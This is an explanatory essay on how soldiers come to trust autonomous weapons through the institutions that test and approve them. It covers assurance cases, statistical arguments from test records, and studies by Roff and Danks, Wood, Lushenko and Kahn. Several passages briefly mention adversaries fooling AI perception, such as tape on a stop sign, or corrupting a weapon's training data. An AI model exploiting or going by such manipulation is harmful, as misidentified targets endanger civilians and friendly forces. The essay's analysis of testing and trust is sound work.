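# Trust in the institutions behind autonomous weapons, and responsibility for their reliability

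## What it means to trust a weapon through the institutions behind it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is essentially the US Department of Defense's definition. Under it, some naval guns and air-defence batteries have had an autonomous mode for decades, as have some munitions that circle over an area until they detect a target. A person decides to switch the weapon on in a certain place and for a certain time, and from then on its sensors and software determine what it fires at.

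Warfighters (the soldiers, sailors, aviators and commanders who use an autonomous weapon or depend on it) cannot meaningfully check its reliability themselves. A rifleman can learn most of what matters about a new rifle by firing a few hundred rounds at the range, but the worrying faults in an autonomous weapon are mostly recognition errors, where the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile or a civilian radar for a military one. Such an error may require a combination of angle, weather and signal that occurs once in a thousand encounters, so somebody who sees ten firings in a career will probably never see it. Warfighters are also unlikely to be able to inspect the software. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper from inside the American military testing community, reports that even professional testers rarely get access to the code and the model's parameters.

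Warfighters rely on institutional trust, which is the willingness to depend on a weapon because one trusts the organisations that built, tested and approved it. Whether this trust is reasonable depends on what those organisations do and how much of their knowledge reaches the warfighter.

### From the requirement to the field

Suppose, for example, that an air force wants a munition that circles over enemy territory, searches for air-defence radars and dives on one when it finds it. Airports use radars too, so the munition has to tell the two kinds apart. The steps below follow American practice in outline. Other countries arrange them differently, and in real programmes the steps overlap and earlier ones are repeated.

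The process starts with a requirement, in which air force officials write down which radars the munition must find, in what terrain and weather, and how rarely it may attack anything else. This sets the munition's required reliability, which is the probability that a system does what it should for a stated task, user, environment and period. The requirement determines what evidence everyone afterwards will look for, though it contains none itself. If the officials forget the case of an airport five kilometres from an enemy battery, nobody later in the process has a clear duty to test it. *Should you Rely on That AI?* (2021), a workshop report from the University of Maryland laboratory ARLIS, also warns that testers measure speed and precision because those are easy to measure, when the mission's success may depend on something else.

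The contractor's engineers turn the requirement into antennas, software and a library of radar signals. They pass on prototypes, a specification and an analysis of what could go wrong. They may never write down other things they know, such as which recordings they used to train the software and which they could not get.

Developmental testing comes next. The programme office and the contractor mostly run it themselves, to check whether the munition meets its specification. It produces test data, a list of faults and a record of which faults the engineers fixed. Razin and Alexander see limited value in such tests, because a system may be right 93 percent of the time and still be unsuitable if it is doing something other than what its operator thinks it is doing.

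Operational testing puts the weapon in the hands of ordinary military users. US law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical users can fight with the weapon, and a Pentagon office outside the armed services oversees it for major programmes. A system can perform very differently in the laboratory and in ordinary work. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinics, they raised costs without raising detection rates, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Operational testers report their judgement of how well the weapon works in use, along with the conditions under which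 they reached it. All the work that produces such evidence is known as test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

Military lawyers then ask whether a force could use the munition lawfully, and above all whether a commander could direct it at military radars and keep it off civilian ones. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not ratified it but conducts reviews under its own policy. The lawyers rely on the testers' evidence, and their opinion may carry conditions.

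Then a senior official reads a few pages summarising years of trials and authorises fielding, perhaps only for certain targets and areas. Instructors turn those pages into manuals and drills, which are the crew's only chance to learn what the testers found out about the munition's limits.

After a weapon is fielded, evidence should flow back from its users. Crews report misfires and odd behaviour, maintainers log faults, and the programme office compares these reports with the testers' predictions and changes the software, the manual or the permitted uses. ARLIS describes a weakness in this process. Contractors typically answer for a military system's performance only until it enters service, when the military department or another contractor takes over its upkeep. That arrangement makes sense for a submarine, but software that keeps changing has no final delivery, so the people who understand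 it best may leave just as it is first used in combat.

The warfighter ends up with a console, a manual, a training course, and whatever other crews say about the weapon. The test data are often secret, and the faults that the programme decided to accept may get a line in the manual or no mention at all. Each handover has to shorten the evidence, because nobody can consult ten thousand pages in combat. The danger is that the qualifications are cut first. A finding that the munition succeeded in 58 out of 60 trials, none of them near an airport, may be reduced to the word "effective", and later to just a signature approving the weapon.

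### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them, which helps clarify the warfighter's position. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he owed them nothing. On her account, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could harm them and is confident that the person will not, which is why trust can be betrayed.

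On this account, only a person, or possibly an organisation, can betray a crew, because a munition has no good will. Hawley (2017) illustrates this in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* with a leaking tent. You should not resent the tent, though you might well resent the person who promised to mend it. Heather Roff and David Danks build on a similar thought when they doubt that soldiers can trust autonomous weapons at all.

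Baier adds that trust usually means entrusting. A trusts B with some valued thing C, and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. The warfighter entrusts the testers with finding the dangerous faults. The testers decide which conditions to try, which anomalies to investigate and when to stop, and the warfighter cannot supervise those choices.

Baier's shopkeeper keeps poison off the shelves partly to protect his profits, and customers can rely on that motive without trusting him. Warfighters can likewise rely on a contractor to fix a fault if leaving it unfixed would lose the contractor its next order. But if admitting the fault would lose it the order, the same motive favours silence, and a crew that relied on commercial interest has nothing left to rely on. In such cases, the contractor has to act from good will, or from something that serves the same purpose.

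Trust is also different from trustworthiness, the qualities that make a person, organisation or system deserve trust whether or not anyone gives it. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes trust as the response and trustworthiness as what we have to judge. More trust is therefore a poor aim in itself. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him for almost two decades, as O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) recall in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*. Nobody thinks they should have trusted him more. O'Neill wants people to place both trust and mistrust well.

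Engineers use a similar idea called calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how well a system performs in the current conditions. People do not calibrate their trust automatically. Razin and Alexander cite research on simulated emergencies in which people followed a robot out of a building after watching it make mistakes that could have killed someone. A crew's confidence in a weapon, or dislike of it, is therefore weak evidence of whether the weapon deserves trust.

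### Whether an organisation can deserve trust

So far the trusted party has been a person, but the warfighter mostly deals with a programme office, a company and a test centre, and seldom knows anybody in them. *Trust in AI* (Balis and Paul O'Neill, 2022), a paper on AI in military command for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls trust at the level of the organisation the hardest kind to achieve and arguably the most critical. Can an organisation be trustworthy in the way a person can, or only reliable, like a well-made car?

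Hawley tentatively concludes that reliability is all we need from groups, because we would lose little by giving up the idea of group trustworthiness. Dozens of people contribute to a test centre's certificate, and perhaps none of them knows that all of it is true. Hawley would compare the certificate to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy without supposing that any of them asserts the reading. If the certificate is misleading, the crew should direct their resentment at the individuals who failed at their part. They can do so without knowing those people's names, just as you can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your door. Hawley also argues that we distinguish trustworthiness from reliability in people because we cannot demand that they be reliable in everything that suits us, so we need a special word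 for the matters in which they owe it to us. But we can simply demand that public institutions be reliable.

Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that we do distinguish trusting organisations from relying on them, and for good reason. Someone who disapproves of the profit motive in medicine may still rely on drug companies to produce a vaccine quickly, because profit will drive them to do so, without trusting them at all. For Bennett, trusting an organisation means being confident that it has a commitment, can deliver on it, and will respond to reasons other people give it. He denies that this is just trust in the organisation's members. We can keep faith in an institution through a complete change of staff, and we can think well of everyone in an office but expect the office to fail because of its internal dysfunction.

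Bennett's view suits weapons better than Hawley's, at least on what to look for. A weapon may serve for thirty years while its programme managers change every few, so confidence in particular people can't last as long as the weapon. The arrangements for who must report a fault, who must read the report and who can stop the firing have to last instead. Hawley's view remains persuasive after an accident. If an organisation takes all the blame, the people inside it may escape blame, and Bennett himself concedes that anger at an organisation may be misplaced if it can feel neither guilt nor another's pain.

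### Why nobody can build trust in

Tate thinks it is a mistake to speak of "building trust in" to AI systems, as officials and executives often do, and he analyzes the word "trust" to show why. He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it can be depended on to do its job well and do nothing undesirable when people use it correctly, and that the people meant to work with it can be depended on to use it correctly. A self-driving car that requires a driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom fails the second condition, however well it drives.

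Even if the radar-hunting munition meets all these conditions, somebody still has to know that it does. Tate compares machine learning today with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know what weight it would bear. What people need in order to trust the weapon also depends on their role. The commander and the official who buys the weapon need justified confidence before they authorise its use. The operator needs a habit of relying on it only where it works well. Congress needs a reason to pay for it, and the public needs to believe that it serves national security within ethical limits. Evidence that satisfies one of these groups may not help another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but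 was of no use to a regulator.

Designers cannot build trust into a weapon as a watchmaker working alone builds accuracy into a watch, because trust arises in other people and changes with what they see, what they hear and what their instructors teach them. Tate does not deny that designers supply much of what makes a system trustworthy, but they cannot supply everyone else's knowledge of it. Testing alone cannot supply that knowledge either, because the results have to reach each audience in a form that answers its question.

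His remedy is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. Engineers in safety and cybersecurity have used such cases for years. One for the munition would open with a claim specific enough to be proved false: trained crews may use this software version against these types of radar, in areas with no civilian radar within twenty kilometres. For that claim to hold, the munition must find the listed radars and leave other emitters alone, and crews must enter the search area correctly when tired and in a hurry. Each of these supporting claims needs evidence from test flights, simulations or trials with crews, and reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The deciding official then compares the confidence this evidence justifies with the confidence the risks and benefits call for. If the evidence justifies too little confidence,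 the choices are to run more tests, narrow the claim, or accept the risk and record who made the decision.

The main merit of an assurance case is that it makes gaps visible, though it does not close them. Tate is confident that assured systems can be achieved with existing tools, while Razin and Alexander, who also recommend assurance cases, expect that some gap will always remain between what testers can know and what a system may do. No test programme covers every situation, so the argument has to extend the evidence to untested situations, where its weaknesses are easiest to miss. The people who write the case usually want the weapon approved, so it needs a reader who has no stake in approval.

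### What a clean test record is worth

A small calculation shows how much stretching may go on. Suppose the testers fly the munition past civilian radars and count each pass without an attack as a success. Let R be the true probability of success on one pass. If the passes are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. With R at 0.99, a run of 299 successes has a probability just under 5 percent, and with any lower R the probability is smaller still. So a munition less than 99 percent reliable would pass this test less than one time in twenty, and that is what testers mean when they claim 95 percent confidence that reliability is at least 0.99. (They do not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this particular munition is good enough.) To find the number of trials for any confidence C, set Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

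n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Rounding up gives these figures for 95 percent confidence:

| Reliability to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

Each additional nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. Showing a reliability of 0.99 with 95% confidence takes 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does. Ten live firings without a failure support a reliability of only about 0.74 at the same confidence. Even a weapon with a reliability of 0.999 would make about ten attacks on civilian radars in ten thousand encounters with them.

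Even these numbers hold only for the conditions the testers sampled. The formula assumes that the trials are independent draws from the situations the weapon will meet in war. Three hundred passes over the same airport in the same clear week are closer to one trial repeated than to three hundred independent trials. Reliability is always relative to a task and a setting. Hawley gives the example of her alarm clock, which she relies on to wake her but not to pass through airport security unqueried. The Patriot air-defence missile met conditions in war that were very different from those in its tests. Before the Iraq war of 2003, as Razin and Alexander recount, its testers had a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war brought tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that no test had included. Simulation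 can supply thousands of extra trials cheaply, but they measure reliability only in the simulator, and somebody has to establish separately that the simulator resembles the world in the ways that matter.

The test results also apply to only one version of the software. If a patch changes how the munition classifies signals, the result is, for statistical purposes, a new munition that has not been tested. Testers may carry the old results over by arguing that the patch did not affect the relevant part. This is often sensible, but the claim needs its own evidence. Software that keeps learning in service changes even without a patch. An enemy can also make the old results obsolete by retuning its radars, even if the software stays the same.

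### Five marks of a trustworthy institution

Warfighters can neither repeat a weapon's trials nor inspect the argument for its reliability, so it makes sense for them to judge the institution that ran the trials and wrote the argument. Five marks of a trustworthy institution appear in the literature, though no single author lists them all: competence, candour about known faults, independence from those who gain from fielding the weapon, responsiveness to users' reports, and accountability.

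Competence is central to most accounts of trust. O'Neill's standards are honesty, competence, and reliability in both, and Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, count belief in the other's competence as part of trusting. A competent test office has engineers who understand learned software, as well as suitable ranges and instruments and enough time. An outsider can judge its competence partly by checking whether its earlier predictions matched what happened in service.

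Candour requires more than publication. O'Neill says that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot follow or assess it. A crew gains more from one plain sentence about airports than from the release of every test log. Worse, Razin and Alexander report that the appearance of transparency can reassure users whether or not there is anything real behind it.

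Independence matters because vendors and contractors, as the same authors note, have an interest in as much trust as possible, while a tester's job is to establish how much trust is warranted. Officials who lead programmes also feel pressure for them to succeed, and may commit more money after repeated failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists among the open questions about trust the old worry that checking up on people is a way of not trusting them. That worry may have some merit between friends, but an organisation that resents outside checks gives strangers a reason to distrust it. An outside tester does know less about the design than the contractor, however, so its independence is of little use without a right to the contractor's data.

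When an institution acts on the problems that users record in a maintenance log, it exercises what Bennett describes as the capacity to take up reasons that others give. Warfighters are the first to encounter conditions that testing did not cover. If their reports lead to changes in the software, the manual or the limits on use, field experience fills some of those gaps. Crews stop writing reports that get no response.

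Answerability means that identifiable people must explain what they did and bear consequences for doing it badly. This gives the resentment Hawley describes a target. But answerability can also undermine the other marks. An engineer who expects to be punished for any fault that comes to light has a reason not to record it. O'Neill also warns that excessive regulation fosters cultures of mere compliance, in which people satisfy the rules and do no more. An office with such a culture could complete every required test without ever asking about the airport.

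### Responsibility before and after

The question "Who is responsible for the weapon's reliability?" can be about forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to make sure something goes well, or backward-looking responsibility, which is being answerable, blameworthy or liable for what has gone wrong. Before the munition enters service, a test director may have the forward-looking duty to find out how it behaves near civilian radars. After it has destroyed an airport's radar, investigators may put the backward-looking question to the test director, the contractor, the official who signed and the commander who chose the search area.

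Responsibility for making a weapon reliable is often separate from responsibility for its failure. A test director can do everything her duty requires and still see the munition fail, because a failure is still possible after 299 trials without one. She has met her forward-looking responsibility, and blaming her would be unfair. Where the law imposes liability regardless of fault, a manufacturer may have to pay damages for a defect even if it was not careless. A commander may have to answer for an attack planned from a manual that left out one of the weapon's limits.

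Still, backward-looking responsibility usually depends on the forward-looking kind. Blaming someone fairly normally requires showing that they had a duty, had the power to carry it out, and knew or should have known what was at stake. An institution settles much of this years before any accident, when it decides who must test what, who may refuse to sign, and what gets recorded. If it divides a duty among forty people, it creates what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which responsibility for the outcome is hard to assign even with every document available. If it gives the duty to nobody, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer but no one can fairly be held responsible. In the case of the forgotten airport, the omission goes back to the officials who wrote the requirement, and they may have left the air force by the time the munition strikes.

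## The argument that soldiers cannot trust autonomous weapons

Heather Roff and David Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers cannot develop trust in an autonomous weapon under the armed forces' current training and procurement practices. They ask whether the trust soldiers already have in their equipment or in one another could extend to such a weapon.

The argument concerns a more capable machine than the Pentagon's definition requires. *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides for a talk, describes a weapon that also recognises shifts in its context and makes plans that reach beyond its immediate goal. According to the slides, such weapons probably belong to the near future. A ship's gun that fires at any fast incoming object meets the Pentagon's definition but makes no plans, so the argument does not cover most of the autonomous weapons that armed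 forces have used for decades.

### Equipment and comrades

According to Roff and Danks, soldiers need only "thin" trust in their equipment. They have to know what it will do in familiar conditions, which they can learn from its past performance. A rifle jams because of a mechanical fault, not for reasons that soldiers would have to understand. Thin trust is roughly what Baier calls reliance.

Soldiers need "thick" trust in their comrades because battle keeps putting them in situations that their training did not cover. To predict what a comrade will do in a new situation, a soldier has to know the values, beliefs and tendencies behind his actions. A sergeant who knows that her machine-gunner never fires at a shape he cannot identify can count on him in a village neither has seen before.

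An autonomous weapon that plans fits neither case. It may do something new even in a familiar setting, and it adapts to unfamiliar ones, so soldiers cannot know in advance what it will do, which rules out thin trust. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in the magazine Increment, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or what it will count as hostile.

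Thick trust also fails, because the weapon has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, and soldiers are unlikely to find out what does produce its choices. Roff and Danks think this problem is worst for weapons that learn, because the categories a machine has learned may not match any that people use. They conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less trust. This is awkward for armed forces, which most want autonomy where nobody can supervise the weapon and they would have to trust it.

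The argument concerns current training, doctrine and practice, all of which an army could change, so it does not show that trust in these weapons is impossible. It also depends on two assumptions that critics can dispute. The first is that thin trust requires a weapon to be predictable in all the conditions that war might produce. The second is that a soldier who cannot trust the weapon as equipment or as a comrade has no other good reason to depend on it.

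### Three changes to current practice

Roff and Danks propose three changes and suggest that an army may need all of them. The first is a specialist handler, a soldier who works with the weapon much as others work with military dogs. Over months, the handler could learn how the weapon behaves and advise the rest of the unit when to depend on it. In effect, the unit would then be trusting the handler, whose reasons its members can understand. But only the handler would have this knowledge, so the unit would lose it if the handler were killed.

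They also suggest training the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, so that every soldier sees how it behaves. Unlike in battle, though, no enemy is trying to deceive the weapon on low-stakes missions. Danks himself expects adversaries to work hard to create situations that fool it. He mentions that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

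The last proposal is a new way of developing and buying these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and what they are for. It requires more of institutions than the others. Engineers would have to explain the weapon to the people who will fight beside it, preferably while the design can still be changed. This would most help the soldiers who take part, but if a weapon stays in service for decades, most of its users will have joined the military after it was designed. They would have to rely on whatever the first users wrote down.

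### Familiarity without understanding

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2026) argues that soldiers can trust a weapon without knowing why it does what it does. Wood points out that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Dog owners often trust their own dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders likewise sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what. Wood thinks that familiarity produces this kind of trust, and that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

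He therefore takes the idea of a handler much further than Roff and Danks do in their slides. He argues that handlers should be present while engineers train the system, because nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger. They should know the training data, watch the system make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether to "take off the leash", and they would refuse if the danger to civilians was too great. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong. Wood adds that handlers bear responsibility for what the machine does.

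*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that software that explains an AI system's decisions mostly helps the engineers who design and repair the system. A soldier needs to know when the weapon will fail, and can learn this without learning how it works inside. An explanation may even do harm if it makes the soldier feel that the machine is unlikely to make mistakes.

Wood is right that people can trust what they do not understand. But he concedes in a footnote to his 2026 article that trust born of familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions, which require at least some technical knowledge, and that owners are not always the best at predicting what their pets will do. A handler could therefore come to trust a weapon more than it deserves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people over-relied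 on automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Months of reliable performance could thus make a handler less watchful by the time the weapon faces an unfamiliar situation.

The comparison with dogs also has limits, most of which Wood acknowledges. A dog's mistake usually has to do with that dog on that day, whereas a mistake by one drone may reveal a fault in every drone that runs the same software. An enemy can corrupt the data the software learns from. A software update can also change a drone overnight, and the handler's intuitions about it may then be wrong. A handler has little chance to get to know a munition that destroys itself on its first mission, so the approach suits drones and ground robots that come back.

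Familiarity can also make soldiers so attached to a robot that they risk their lives for it. Wood repeats a report that an American bomb-disposal soldier, in tears, brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop and asked whether it could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Armies buy such robots partly so that machines take the risks instead of people. Wood suggests pairing the handler with a program, which engineers could load into a new robot when the old one is lost. He expects each generation of soldiers to continue to have trouble balancing attachment and detachment.

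### Reliable at what, and in whose hands

Wood also disputes the claim that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for thin trust. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), he says that reliability depends on the task and setting, and stresses that it also depends on the user. A rifle may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine keeps sand out of the breech. An autonomous weapon depends on even more people. Wood thinks an army needs at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep one robotic rifleman working, and their skill affects how well it performs.

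Prediction also depends on the person. The designer of a complicated machine may be able to say precisely what it will do in a given place, while a layperson can only guess. If Wood is right, calling a weapon "unpredictable" is incomplete without saying for whom and at what task. Danks is closer to this view than one might expect, since in the Increment interview he describes the systems that concern him as ones whose functioning is not entirely predictable "given the knowledge of the person deploying the system."

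A narrow enough task can make even a crude weapon predictable. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot distinguish military emitters from civilian ones. If a commander fires one where both are present, it may well hit the civilian emitter. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the commander, since the missile did what its designers said it would. He also imagines a fully autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a fixed area and a short period. He thinks its users could do without direct oversight, much as artillery crews make no new judgements between shells. But a soldier in the trench may try to surrender, which complicates the example.

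Users can therefore have thin trust in an autonomous weapon if they keep its task narrow. But each restriction gives up some of the autonomy that the army paid for, so Roff and Danks are still right that a wider task makes the weapon more useful and its behaviour harder to foresee.

Wood's account also doesn't explain where users get their knowledge. A marine learns how sand affects a rifle by using it in the desert, but a commander learns from an instructor or a manual that a missile cannot recognise civilian emitters. Competent use therefore depends on what the testers and engineers passed on, and it is unfair to call the commander negligent if the manual leaves this limitation out.

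### Trusting the institution instead

Roff and Danks consider trust in the machine, but a soldier might instead trust the institutions behind it, as she already does with body armour and ammunition made by people she has never met. She would then not have to predict the weapon's behaviour or understand its choices herself. The engineers could understand the weapon for her, which fits Wood's view that explanations are mainly useful to engineers.

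Ammunition, however, mostly meets conditions that its testers anticipated, and Roff and Danks built their argument around situations that nobody did. Can an institution's word cover those? A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let q be the share of encounters in war that fall outside the tested conditions. If the weapon's reliability is R₁ inside those conditions and R₂ outside them, its overall reliability is

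R = (1 − q)R₁ + qR₂

Suppose the testers have established an R₁ of 0.99 for the radar-hunting munition, but one encounter in ten is of a kind they never tried. As far as they know, R₂ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall reliability lies somewhere between 0.891 and 0.991. Ten thousand more trials in the old conditions would hardly narrow that range. Reducing q to one encounter in a hundred would narrow it to between about 0.980 and 0.990.

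A soldier can assume that an honest and diligent test director reported the faults she found, but her honesty is no evidence of how the weapon will behave in conditions she never tested. An institution therefore differs from the trusted comrade in Roff and Danks's argument, who can use his own judgement when he meets something new. The test director is not present when the weapon is used in new conditions, and the weapon does not share her values.

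An institution can still argue from tested cases to untested ones, as an assurance case does. If the munition's engineers know which features of a signal the software responds to, they have some basis for predicting how it will treat a type of radar they never recorded. The argument is weaker the less they understand the software, and they may understand very little of a large neural network.

The institution can also reduce q by stating which conditions its evidence covers and forbidding use outside them. Danks asks how developers can tell users in which contexts a system will work and in which it probably will not. He wants a person to look at the weapon and its surroundings and make a final decision before it starts its mission. This works when the crew can tell whether the weapon would be operating within the permitted conditions. They can find an airport on a map, but they may have no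 way of knowing that the enemy retuned its radars last night. The weapon may not detect the change either. Danks observes that AI researchers are good at building systems that work in a particular context and less good at building ones that recognise when the context has changed. A munition that circles for hours may also meet conditions different from those its crew checked at launch, and by then it is too late to recall it.

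For untested situations, an institution can honestly make promises only about its own conduct. It can promise to state the limits of its evidence, to keep the weapon within those limits and to act when crews report something new. Soldiers can reasonably trust these promises if the institution has kept them before. But if a commander sends a weapon into conditions that nobody could describe in advance, testers cannot vouch for what it will do there, and Roff and Danks's argument still holds.

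### What soldiers' trust responds to

Researchers have begun to ask soldiers directly about their trust. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He reported the results in *Trust but verify* (2024), an essay first published by West Point's Modern War Institute. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. Each read nine scenarios in which American forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features at random so that he could estimate the effect of each separately. These included the technology's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy, the expected casualties and who regulated it.

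*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives figures that evidently come from the same survey. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

| Feature of the technology | Mean trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 | 0.64–0.72 |
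| Used for protection | 0.66 | 0.62–0.69 |

Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, and using the technology to gather intelligence rather than carry out strikes raised it by 0.07. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so both effects are less than half a step. Every average in the table is on the trusting side of neutral, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. The officers preferred some human control to full autonomy, and they trusted the technology more when it spared civilians, protected their own side and contributed to the mission.

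International regulation also raised their trust, and a lack of oversight lowered it, even in scenarios where China or Russia had adopted similar technology, although earlier research that Lushenko cites found that regulation made no difference to the general public's support for AI. The finding on regulation is the closest his survey comes to institutional trust, but it is not very close, because a treaty may assure an officer that using a weapon is lawful without showing whether anybody has tested it well. Lushenko also raises the possibility that broad international oversight helps to spread the blame if civilians die, which could make an officer feel safer without teaching them anything about the weapon.

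Lushenko writes in the essay that the survey used a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy, which limits how far the results generalize. The 2026 article presents the findings as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, although the scenario describes an army adopting a new technology on the battlefield. Lushenko also gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities in November 2023, and they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. The cadets were also more willing to accept lower accuracy, especially if the technology contributed a great deal to the mission.

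Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one thinks it will reliably perform as expected, and he equates this with the predictability-based trust that Roff and Danks describe. His survey therefore measures thin trust in machines that respondents read about in short descriptions.

The US Army's Armaments Center has been trying to measure trust among soldiers who handle real weapons, on behalf of a Pentagon centre founded in 2023 that studies how to measure and evaluate calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in all, from a tabletop war game to live firing with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot. The researchers used existing questionnaires but also wrote new questions, because most of the data behind the existing ones came from civilians or young military personnel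 with little field experience. Some of the new questions asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as giving covering fire or avoiding friendly fire.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that shows which answers rise and fall together, to check whether the new questions measured trust. The answers formed four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it included positive questions about trust that counted in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

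Equipment failures were a more basic problem in their live-fire trials. They had planned to compare three groups of soldiers whose drones succeeded to different degrees, a sensible way to test whether trust follows performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers adjusted its sights and finished a round of practice. The team was still analysing its data when it published, so the paper has no result on how well soldiers' trust matches what a weapon can do. By the team's description, its questions are about the device and how it compares with a human comrade, not about the people who tested it.

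The best evidence on whether soldiers listen to testers comes from an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most cases they then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the rest they received no advice. Each participant judged ten aircraft, and the description of the adviser changed from one to the next. For some aircraft the researchers said that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and for others that its testing and training were still going on.

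In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 civilians in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched answers at a rate of 0.085 when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 0.046 when they heard that testing was still under way. They switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an algorithm (0.065) or a human (0.061). The civilians switched more often overall, but the information about testing hardly affected their rate (0.117 against 0.114).

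Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But they randomised whether the advice was correct separately from what they said about testing, so the cadets were responding to a description, "extensively tested", that had no bearing on whether the adviser was right. Outside the experiment, extensive testing is usually some evidence of reliability, and it is reasonable to give it weight. The same habit would leave the cadets exposed to an institution that falsely claimed to have tested a weapon thoroughly.

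A simpler possible explanation for the cadets' lower rate of switching is that they were better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52 percent, little better than chance. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice on it. The cadets' sensitivity to testing is harder to explain by skill, because it is a difference between conditions within the same group.

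All three research programmes mainly measure trust in machines or in advice. Only the West Point experiment shows soldiers responding to a claim about testing, and it didn't specify who had done the tests. A direct study of institutional trust would show soldiers the same weapon with the same test record, but vary who they were told had run the tests. If they trusted the weapon more when the tester was an independent office than when it was the manufacturer, the difference would measure how much their trust depended on the institution that did the testing.

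### Whom the weapon is for

Military documents often discuss trust, but they seldom mention soldiers' trust in the people who test their weapons. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian defence documents, gives two examples. A 2021 US Navy strategy on autonomous systems has a category called institutional trust, which covers how the Navy itself should assess a machine and the people working with it. The British Army lists soldiers' trust in machines, military regulators' trust in soldiers and society's trust in the regulators, but not soldiers' trust in the regulators.

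The study's more basic objection is that officials who promise trustworthy and ethical systems turn a political question into a technical one. They discuss whether a weapon works as intended, but not whom they will use it against or why. Some of the documents also assume that their own side will build trustworthy weapons and its enemies will not. A 2017 report for the US Navy, for instance, says adversaries are "almost certainly willing to tolerate less trust" in new autonomous systems.

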